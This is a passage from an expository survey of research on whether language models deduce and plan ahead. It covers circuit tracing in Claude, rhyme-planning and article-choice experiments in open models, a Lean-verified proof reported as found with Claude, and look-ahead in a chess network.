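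In English, Gemini 3 Pro rejected nearly all of the nine disputed forms when they were about things that exist, but accepted nearly all of them when they were about things that don't, such as unicorns. Its answers followed different rules depending on the subject matter, and they presupposed existence only when the things didn't exist. The test contains no ordinary fallacies like the one about roses, so even GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show that it would reject them.

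Some reasoning models now follow formal logic where most people wouldn't. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on 200 problems. The models were almost perfect when formal logic and ordinary judgement agreed. But they also accepted the inference from "2 + 2 is not 5" to "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside". Textbook logic counts any "if" sentence with a false first part as true, while most people would say the car has nothing to do with the sum. One model used this rule in its written reasoning. When the researchers asked the models to judge by common sense, the answers moved only part of the way towards ordinary judgement.

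The evidence against imitation has changed since Lampinen's comparison. Earlier models made mistakes that people make, which fitted the idea that they were copying people's arguments. The models Ozeki and colleagues tested make mistakes by ordinary standards because they apply a formal rule too strictly. They may have learned the rule from logic textbooks, but they apply it to sentences about blue cars that no textbook is likely to contain.

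Some models still show this bias. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models prompted to reason step by step often wrote logical-looking steps towards whichever answer was more plausible. Beliefs also interfere when a model has to revise a conclusion, which differs from deduction because new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type.

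Small models can learn to ignore content if someone trains them to. In SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition for research groups, systems had to judge syllogisms without being swayed by their content. One part of the competition added irrelevant premises and also scored whether a system picked out the relevant ones, according to Politecnico di Torino's *Project Proposal* (2025). *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula for the basic task:

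score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much a system's accuracy depends on believability. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the real names. It reached 96.34 per cent accuracy with a content effect of 2.15. Even this small content effect reduced its combined score to 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15), or 44.86, less than half its accuracy. The result shows that a fairly small network can learn to judge the form of an argument, though this one had special training for the task.

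### From Dallas to Austin

None of these tests shows what happens inside a model. The FregeLogic paper describes earlier research that found a three-stage mechanism for syllogisms in language models. The mechanism suppresses the term that the two premises share, such as "mammals" in the argument about whales, and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. Other components feed it information about what is believable. If that is right, belief affects the logical work while it is going on, rather than coming from a separate system that competes with logic at the end.

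*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a simpler inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Given the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have associated Dallas and the word "capital" directly with Austin.

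The researchers built a replacement model, which approximates the original using features that people can interpret, and traced how these features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". A direct path also led from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

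A diagram from an approximate copy is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by changing the original's activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features almost unchanged. The model therefore kept the two pieces of information at least partly separate until it combined them.

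In the most revealing experiment, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, even though the prompt still said Dallas. If it had been relying only on the direct association between Dallas and Austin, activating the California features should not have produced the right capital for California. Other substitutions worked too, though places that weren't American states sometimes needed stronger activation.

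This meets the test, because changing an internal premise changed the conclusion to match. It is much weaker evidence that the model can tell whether an argument is valid, because Claude recalled both facts from its training instead of reading them as premises, and it never had to reject a conclusion that didn't follow. Raymond Arnold describes human thought as one idea prompting the next, and on that account a person might also get from Dallas to Austin by two quick associations.

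The researchers also chose an example on which their method worked. They say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reaches a conclusion through an intermediate step in a single forward pass, but not how often it does so.

### A small network that works backwards

Researchers can describe a mechanism more completely in a tiny network trained on one problem. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through branching trees, each with 16 numbered points. The network received the links in random order, followed by the goal and the starting point, and had to output the path between them. The task is an abstract version of the proofs in PrOntoQA, where each link stands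 for a rule such as "every cat is a carnivore".

After training on 150,000 trees, the network solved 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones, whose answers it could not have memorised. It also could not write out intermediate steps before choosing where to go.

Suppose 4 leads to 9 and 2, 9 leads to 7 and 5, and 2 leads to 11. The start is 4 and the goal is 5. The first layer stores with each point the point that leads to it, so 5 is now stored with 9. It also copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next move. The second layer looks up what leads to 5 and finds 9. The third looks up what leads to 9 and finds 4, the start. The network has now traced the whole path and writes 9. Computer scientists call this backward chaining. With six layers, the network can trace back at most five links this way.

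Brinkmann and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the output of one layer's look-up with the output from a different tree. They chose otherwise different trees in which the look-up should have found the same point. If the explanation was right, the swap should do no harm. For paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

For longer paths, the network traces several pieces at once, stores them at positions in the prompt that it no longer needs, and joins them where they overlap. As a fallback, it favours a next point that leads somewhere over a dead end, which is often right but doesn't depend on the goal. The same network therefore deduces when the path is short enough and partly guesses when it isn't. Measuring its accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

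Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed to learn a very similar procedure on path-star graphs. One likely reason for the difference is that random trees include many short paths, which let a network learn to trace one link, then two, then three. A network can also avoid the limit on depth by writing out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that transformers can learn to write the path from the goal back to the start and then reverse it.

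Brinkmann's experiment shows that a network trained to predict the next token can learn a procedure for deduction, but it doesn't show that large language models use the same one. The small network was given only trees, and its input used separate tokens for the two ends of a link, which made the first look-up easier than in ordinary prose. Most of the analysis also covered only one ordering of the links. Brinkmann and colleagues say their findings don't support the broader claim that transformers can reason in general.

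### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a much harder test of deduction, because a proof can need thousands of steps and a single invalid one ruins it. In ordinary prose, a model can hide a gap behind a confident phrase, and a tired reader may miss it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, leaves no room for this. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The pharmacy that shuts on Sundays makes a very short Lean proof:

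```
example (Sunday Shut : Prop)
    (rule : Sunday → Shut)
    (today : Sunday) : Shut := rule today
```

The second line contains the assumption that if it is Sunday, the pharmacy is shut. The third contains the assumption that it is Sunday, and the conclusion that the pharmacy is shut. The proof, "rule today", applies the rule to the fact. If someone assumed that the pharmacy is shut and used the same rule to conclude that it is Sunday, Lean would reject the proof, however plausible the conclusion was.

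On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is that all the points where a certain function encoding the prime numbers equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The proof has about 17 million lines of code. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published only a four-page note with it and no conventional paper.

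The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. This matters because a computer can correctly check a proof of the wrong theorem. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the one in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checking programs written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

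Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an unproved assumption. The same autumn, in September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI had also fully formulated its results in Lean.

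This is the strongest behavioural evidence that a system built around a language model can produce deductions. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had published one. Finding the hypothesis believable would not have been enough either, since most mathematicians already believed it and still couldn't prove it. A string of buzzwords, like those Arnold's mathematician friend had seen students write, would fail a Lean check within the first few lines.

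A checker alone can't explain the success, because it can reject a bad proof but not find a good one. Suppose a proof required 100 choices between two valid steps, and only one set of choices led to the theorem. There would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible routes, or about 10³⁰, far too many to try at random. Something has to choose promising steps, and GPT-3 did this badly in Saparov and He's experiment.

The Lean code doesn't show how much of that choosing Claude did. Alpöge guided the approach, and a line of code looks the same whether a person or a model had the idea behind it. The check also can't show whether Claude saw why a step followed or tried many steps and kept those that Lean accepted. On the procedure reading, a critic can still say that Claude's method was unlike human deduction, although mathematicians also find proofs through analogy, guesses and failed attempts, and work out afterwards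 whether each step follows.

A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. The Lean and Mathlib communities hope that mathematicians will explain the proof's new ideas. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. Explaining the ideas could show what the proof has in common with earlier mathematics, but to find out how Claude arrived at them, researchers would need to examine the model's activity while it worked.

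## Do models choose later words before they write the earlier ones?

Claude's proof runs to millions of lines, but researchers can trace a model's activity in detail only through much shorter texts, such as a line of verse. A person writing the second line of a couplet may think of the rhyming word first and then work out how to lead up to it. A language model might do the same, or it might write whatever fits and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers can't tell from the finished text which one the model used.

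### How researchers draw a circuit

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention copies information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on the information at each position. Most of the individual numbers inside an MLP respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a much wider network that takes the same input as the MLP and has to reproduce its output. If h is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, the transcoder first computes

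z = f(W₁h + b₁)

where f typically turns negative numbers into zero. It then estimates the MLP's output as

W₂z + b₂

Each number in z is the strength of one feature. Training penalises activity in z as well as errors in the output, so only a small share of the features are active on any one token, and many features each represent a single concept. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per model layer. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts where it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. If it is most active in texts that mention accountants and makes the token "accountant" more likely, they call it an "accountant" feature.

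A feature circuit is a diagram of how features affect one another on one piece of text. To draw it, researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoders and hold attention fixed as it was when the model processed that text. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. Suppose an active feature has strength 2 and adds the direction (1, 0.5) to the model's activity, and a later feature at the same position has input weights (2, −1). The first feature contributes 2 × (1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) = 3 to the second, so the researchers draw an arrow of weight 3 from the first to the second. They then delete the weakest features and arrows and group features with similar meanings.

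The diagram leaves out some of the model's computation because transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs exactly. With attention held fixed, it also doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Researchers therefore treat a circuit as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model, as in the Dallas experiment.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the subject jointly promoting "rabbit" only at the last moment.

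Important parts of the circuit were at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it". These activated features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features made "rabbit" more likely as the last word of the second line.

The same features also affected the words in between. The researchers drew a circuit for the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line has no comparison because hunger can be a habit, whereas it can only be like a rabbit.

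In another experiment, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

They also added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. Without either feature, Claude followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes, but both lead naturally to their last word. In another poem, the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

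This is latent planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation of the later word produces that word and shapes the words that lead up to it. How often Claude does this is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Claude may have written without a plan. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how often Claude chooses a word in advance, because it measures how well Claude writes towards a word that researchers have chosen. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters.

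### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen drew circuits for five of the publicly downloadable Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was the one about the person who handles financial records, in which the model has to write "an" before "accountant". They used 458 such descriptions of jobs and objects. "A" was correct for 353 of them, so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77 per cent without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore calculated recall for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of cases needing "an" in which the model wrote it.

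Every model had recall above 80 per cent for "a". The two smallest models wrote "a" every time, so their recall for "an" was zero. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model had recall above 80 per cent for "an".

The small models failed despite having the necessary knowledge. In a second task, they had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The right continuation is "is 1", but they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They got the subtraction right but didn't use the answer to choose the verb.

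In the 14-billion model's circuit for the accountant sentence, features for accounting activated features that promote "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an". When the researchers set the planning features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an" where it was needed, but its use of "a" hardly changed. Strengthening the features where a model had failed helped only with "an". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the coming noun matters mainly when the model needs "an" instead.

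Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the planning features promote the article directly. The direction that an "accountant" feature adds to the model's activity might resemble the direction for "an". In that case, the feature would promote both words without the model preparing anything. They changed the planning features while freezing all the others, so that only a direct link could have an effect. Removing the planning features then did less harm than before, and strengthening them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Much of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those for "an". In another test, they strengthened the planning features while the model continued a children's story. The model often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, which also counts against a fixed link between the noun and the article.

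One possible objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so no later word is involved. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, give a better answer using words that no model could have met before. They studied three models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and found a direction that separates tokens beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted it to words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", and it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

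Kim and Lee then invented tokens that varied only along this direction. They put each one into a Chinese sentence that gave no clue to the English article and asked the models to translate it into English. As the token moved from the consonant end to the vowel end, the models shifted from "a" to "an". Because the tokens were invented, the models can't have learned "an" and the token as a single phrase.

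In ordinary writing, the noun isn't in the prompt, so the model has to anticipate it when choosing "a" or "an". Kim and Lee trained a probe to predict the noun from the model's activity as it chose the article. In the best layers, the right noun was among the probe's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than in the same test with randomly chosen words. They then used the probe in reverse to find the part of the activity that represented the coming noun's sound, and changed only that part. In the best layer of each model, this reversed about 84 to 90 per cent of the model's choices between "a" and "an".

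Kim and Lee kept only passages in which the model already predicted the article and noun that actually came next, so even models this small could succeed, although the smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an". Their result is good evidence of how a model gets the article right, but not of how often it does.

Preparing for one word is a very small amount of planning, but it bears directly on whether training on text can produce any. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the article task with the Qwen-3 base models, which did slightly better than the versions trained to follow instructions. The base models did worse than those versions on "is" and "are", perhaps because instruction training includes a lot of arithmetic. So predicting text was enough to teach a network to choose an article to suit a noun it had not yet written.

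### Couplets without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen next looked for longer plans. They had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and had each model add a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent when counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

The larger models' circuits mostly looked like improvisation with a late correction. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan until about halfway through the line, when features that signal the approaching end of a line became active. These directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picked up features for the sound "-ayed", which eventually led to "laid". When the researchers strengthened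 the end-of-line features, the models rhymed more than two words too early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, a fairly high rate given that they rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention. The words in the middle of the second line changed too.

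But the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers cut the last word off both the new line and the original one, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either line. The rhyme features therefore influenced how the line ended, but the model seldom seemed to choose the earlier words to lead up to that ending.

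There were some exceptions in the largest model, where a feature for "night" was active in a few couplets before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features while the models continued children's stories sometimes led them to write phrases like "had a recurring dream", which suit the coming word. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the altered stories made sense, contained the word and led up to it.

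Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns this kind of preparation late because it is demanding and training gives little incentive for it. Under teacher forcing, which also caused trouble on the path-star graph, the model predicts each word from the real preceding text rather than from its own output. If it fails to prepare for a rhyme, it predicts the words leading up to the rhyme a little less accurately, but it never has to finish a line that its own word choices have spoiled.

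### The same question, another answer

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much more general conclusion, that "implicit planning is a universal mechanism" present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families without using transcoders. For each model, they recorded its activity on the last word of many lines with one rhyme, such as "sick", and many lines with another, such as "pain". They then calculated

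steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "pain" lines − average activity for "sick" lines)

and added this to the model's activity on the last word of a new line ending in "-ick". In nearly every model, the second line now rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model's lines normally rhyme with anything.

Maar and colleagues also found that the earlier words in the models' lines led towards the rhyme. In one example, "And stood for years, enduring every trick" follows a line ending in "brick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to finish what was left. With no rhyme to match, an "-ick" word should be rare unless the rest of the line leads to one. In all 23 models, words from the original rhyme group turned up more often than words from the other groups. Lines written under steering led to their new rhymes about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.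 Gemma 2 9B had followed "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain why one found preparation and the other found little. Their tests also differed. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, and a word or two at the end can be enough for that, as when "in the" makes "night" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the altered line suited the new rhyme better than the original line did, which is harder to achieve. Maar and colleagues' analysis of Gemma 2 9B also suggests late preparation, because the parts of the model that carried the rhyme usually affected the next word only towards the end of the line.

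Another weakness of their test is that the average activity may reflect the subject of the lines as well as their sound, since lines that end in "light" or "night" are often about the dark. A steered line might then lead to "light" because of its subject rather than because the model prepared for a rhyme.

Steering on the last word of the first line has a more basic problem. If the line ends in "brick", the model can look back at that word whenever it needs the rhyme. Changing the activity there is a bit like changing the word in the prompt, which would change the rhyme even if the model improvised. It resembles the earlier example of changing a 6 to a 7 in a model that counts in twos. A change at the line break is more informative because nothing written there determines the rhyme. If altering the activity there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied or worked out something at the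 line break for later use.

### Where the rhyme is kept

Ma and Rui compared the two places in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model was continuing the "fright" line, they replaced its activity at one position with activity from the "fear" line. When this worked, the model wrote a continuation like "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the share of continuations that rhymed with the other line when they replaced the activity in every layer.

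| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the information it held at the line break. Its rhyme depended on activity at the last word in the early layers, and on activity at the line break from about layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the units within a layer that each copy information between positions. Each figure in the table comes from only five pairs of lines, with 20 continuations per pair, but the difference between 67 per cent and 7 per cent is too large to be an accident of sampling.

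The other models kept attending to the first line's rhyme word as they wrote the second line, even though probes could often detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest of them. They may still have planned, because a model can refer back to the first line at every word and still choose those words to lead to a rhyme. But for most of these models, evidence of planning has to come from the words that lead up to the rhyme, and that evidence is weak.

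Size can't be the only reason for the difference, since Llama-3 70B is much larger than Gemma-3 27B. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. The two teams used different interventions on different poems, so their agreement on Gemma-3 27B makes an error in either method less likely.

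In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Claude's mechanism in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin added a feature for "around" to Gemma 2 2B at the line break. "Around" became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, producing lines like "Around the town, she went about". The lines still ended in the rhyme the poem called for.

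That experiment might have failed because of how Jacopin chose the features. Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by working back from the rhyming word. Jacopin instead searched for features that promote particular words, which tend to act on the next token. So Jacopin ran a second experiment without features, replacing all of Gemma 2 2B's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that needed a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the swap. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much more capable model, so Jacopin sees this result as limiting which models the Claude finding applies to, not as refuting it.

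### What counts as choosing a word

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, the model Jacopin later tested, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their definition of planning, which requires an effect on the words before the planned one. Features for sounds like "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", promoted "habit" only when the model reached the last word. Gemma's rhyme was as good as the one Claude had planned for the same line, but Gemma apparently hadn't planned its own.

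In programming, the same small model sometimes did plan by this definition. Of 60 short tasks that it could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left 36 undecided. The base version of the model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, features for a later minus sign led it to a wrong formula, and it produced the right one when the researchers suppressed those features. The researchers conclude that instruction training improves planning that a base model can already do.

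Some of these 13 cases are less convincing than the rabbit. One task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Suppressing a feature that promoted "2" made the model abandon the formula, so the researchers counted the feature as a plan to write the "2" in "n + 2". But they traced the plan back to a feature on the word "find" near the start of the instruction, apparently before the model had read what it was supposed to find. A model's activity at one word can't depend on the words after it, so that earlier feature can't have been a plan for this formula, although features at later positions might have been.

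Nainani and colleagues exclude words that are already in the prompt, because the later word has to be one that the model chose. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to write a sentence with a set length and last word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths below 11 words, nearly all its sentences had the right number of words. The model was good at fitting a sentence to these requirements, but the user had chosen the last word.

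Planning a rhyme is also less specific than planning a word. A writer who knows that a line has to end in "-ight" has narrowed the choice but hasn't yet settled on "night". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" itself, while Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui mainly studied whether a line would end in a certain sound. The best evidence that a model selects a particular word in advance therefore comes from Claude's couplets and from the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on which noun is coming.

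Dong and his colleagues use the loosest definition, which requires only a successful probe. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated that group's experiment with animal stories, the probes had to tell the four most common animals apart. On Llama-3 8B, they scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 in every layer after the first, much as in the original. But most stories kept the same animal after the swap of activity described earlier, so the activity the probes read apparently did little to determine the animal.

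Even where models do plan words, nobody has found a single part that does it for every task. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for between 59 and 93 per cent of the effect of steering in four couplets. The same heads did little when the model answered questions, where a different head seemed to matter most. Hanna and Ameisen also found different circuits for articles and for couplets. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the situations where preparing for a later word most improves their predictions.

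## How far ahead do models look, and do they compare alternatives?

When Claude continued the carrot couplet, it had two endings available, "rabbit" and "habit". Nobody showed that it worked out where each would lead and compared the results, as the lieutenant at the highway sign did with his rescue equipment.

Holding a target in mind means representing one possible future and acting to reach it, while search means representing several, evaluating them and choosing one. A chess player who follows a single line of moves to checkmate looks far ahead without searching. A player who compares every legal move by what it captures is searching, but only one move deep. How far ahead a model looks and whether it compares alternatives therefore need separate evidence.

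### Work done early for later tokens

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* distinguishes two reasons a transformer's activity at one token might be useful at later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token because it will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later.

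Ordinary training encourages pre-caching, which means storing information at one position for use at later ones. If the network predicts the fiftieth token badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and at the earlier positions that fed into it. Myopic training blocks the adjustment to earlier positions. A myopic network can still read its earlier activity, but training never adjusts it to store something there for later. The difference in error between an ordinary network and a myopic one shows how much pre-caching helps.

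They first tried an artificial task that strongly favours pre-caching. A small network reads a series of random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each step it usually has to repeat the latest number, but with probability p it must instead give

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

It is hard for a two-layer network to calculate ten sines at once, but much easier to calculate each sine when its number arrives and add them up later. Ordinary networks learned to do this even when p was 0.01, although about 90 per cent of the sines would then never be needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

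Pre-caching made much less difference in ordinary text. Networks of GPT-2's smallest size, trained on passages of 64 tokens, had an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could not read earlier tokens scored 5.33. The myopic network therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of that benefit at this size.

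In Pythia, a family of open models, the difference grew with size across models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers took models that had already had ordinary training and continued training them in one form or the other, so part of the difference may come from how much a larger model had to unlearn. The largest model had only about a sixtieth of GPT-3's parameters. The trend makes it likely that GPT-3 did more pre-caching than GPT-2, but nobody measured it in GPT-3.

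A network that computes a sine before it needs the value is pre-caching, or preparing for later output. This is not yet planning, because the network has no goal to choose and no actions to compare.

### Later steps and untaken paths

*Internal Planning in Language Models* asks how much of the computation on a prompt bears on tokens the model will write later. The researchers trained transformers of the smallest GPT-3 size on several tasks. Another network then compressed all of a model's activity on a prompt into a single code from a fixed list. They did the same for the model's last-layer activity just before it chose a later token, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

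I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose the prompt has two equally common codes, and so does the later token. If the prompt's first code always occurs with the token's first code, and the second with the second, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 80 per cent of the time, it is 0.28 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero. The researchers compared mutual information values across positions within one experiment and did not treat them as a score for planning.

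One task was to continue sentences generated by an artificial grammar. Activity on the prompt contained the most information about the next token, and about a fifth as much about the token ten places after that. This makes sense because the grammar's rules mostly link neighbouring tokens, so preparing further ahead would have helped little. Much larger models show a similar decline in ordinary text, where Ma and Rui's probes were steadily less accurate at predicting more distant tokens.

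The other task was to find a path of four or six points through a graph, given its links in random order. On the shorter paths, the network's activity on the prompt contained more information about the second point after the start than about the first, instead of steadily less about each later point. The second point is next to the goal, so the researchers suggest that the network may have worked backwards, a method the networks in the path-star experiment failed to learn. The same kind of network therefore prepared further ahead when the task required it.

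Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. After a network wrote one correct path, the researchers measured how much its activity while reading the prompt revealed about the other two. That activity revealed 7.6 times as much about the unused correct path as about the decoy when the paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. The network found a correct path in 92 per cent of the short cases and 60 per cent of the long ones.

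So the network's activity contained information about a path it didn't take. But a network that traces links back from the goal would reach both correct paths without comparing them. Both paths were equally long, so neither was preferable. The result also doesn't show that the unused path influenced the choice.

### A chess network without its search program

Chess is a better place to look for search because a puzzle often has one best line of play, so researchers know which future moves to check for. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. Like AlphaGo, Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program, but the paper uses the network alone. The network, a 15-layer transformer, treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability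 in one forward pass.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not, to leave out those that simple rules of thumb can solve. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

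For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly different position, for example by removing a piece, in which Leela no longer favoured the same move. They ran Leela on both positions and copied the activity on one square, in one layer, from the altered position into the original. In the middle layers, copying the activity on the square where White's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. Copying the activity on the most influential of the squares not directly involved lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to 37 per cent.

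An attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. When the researchers cut that one link, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect. Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece, such as the knight. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the later move's landing square. This hid the consequences of that move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. A probe also identified the later move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

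Together these experiments are strong evidence that Leela uses a later move to choose its current one. They used hard puzzles that Leela solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares that line with others.

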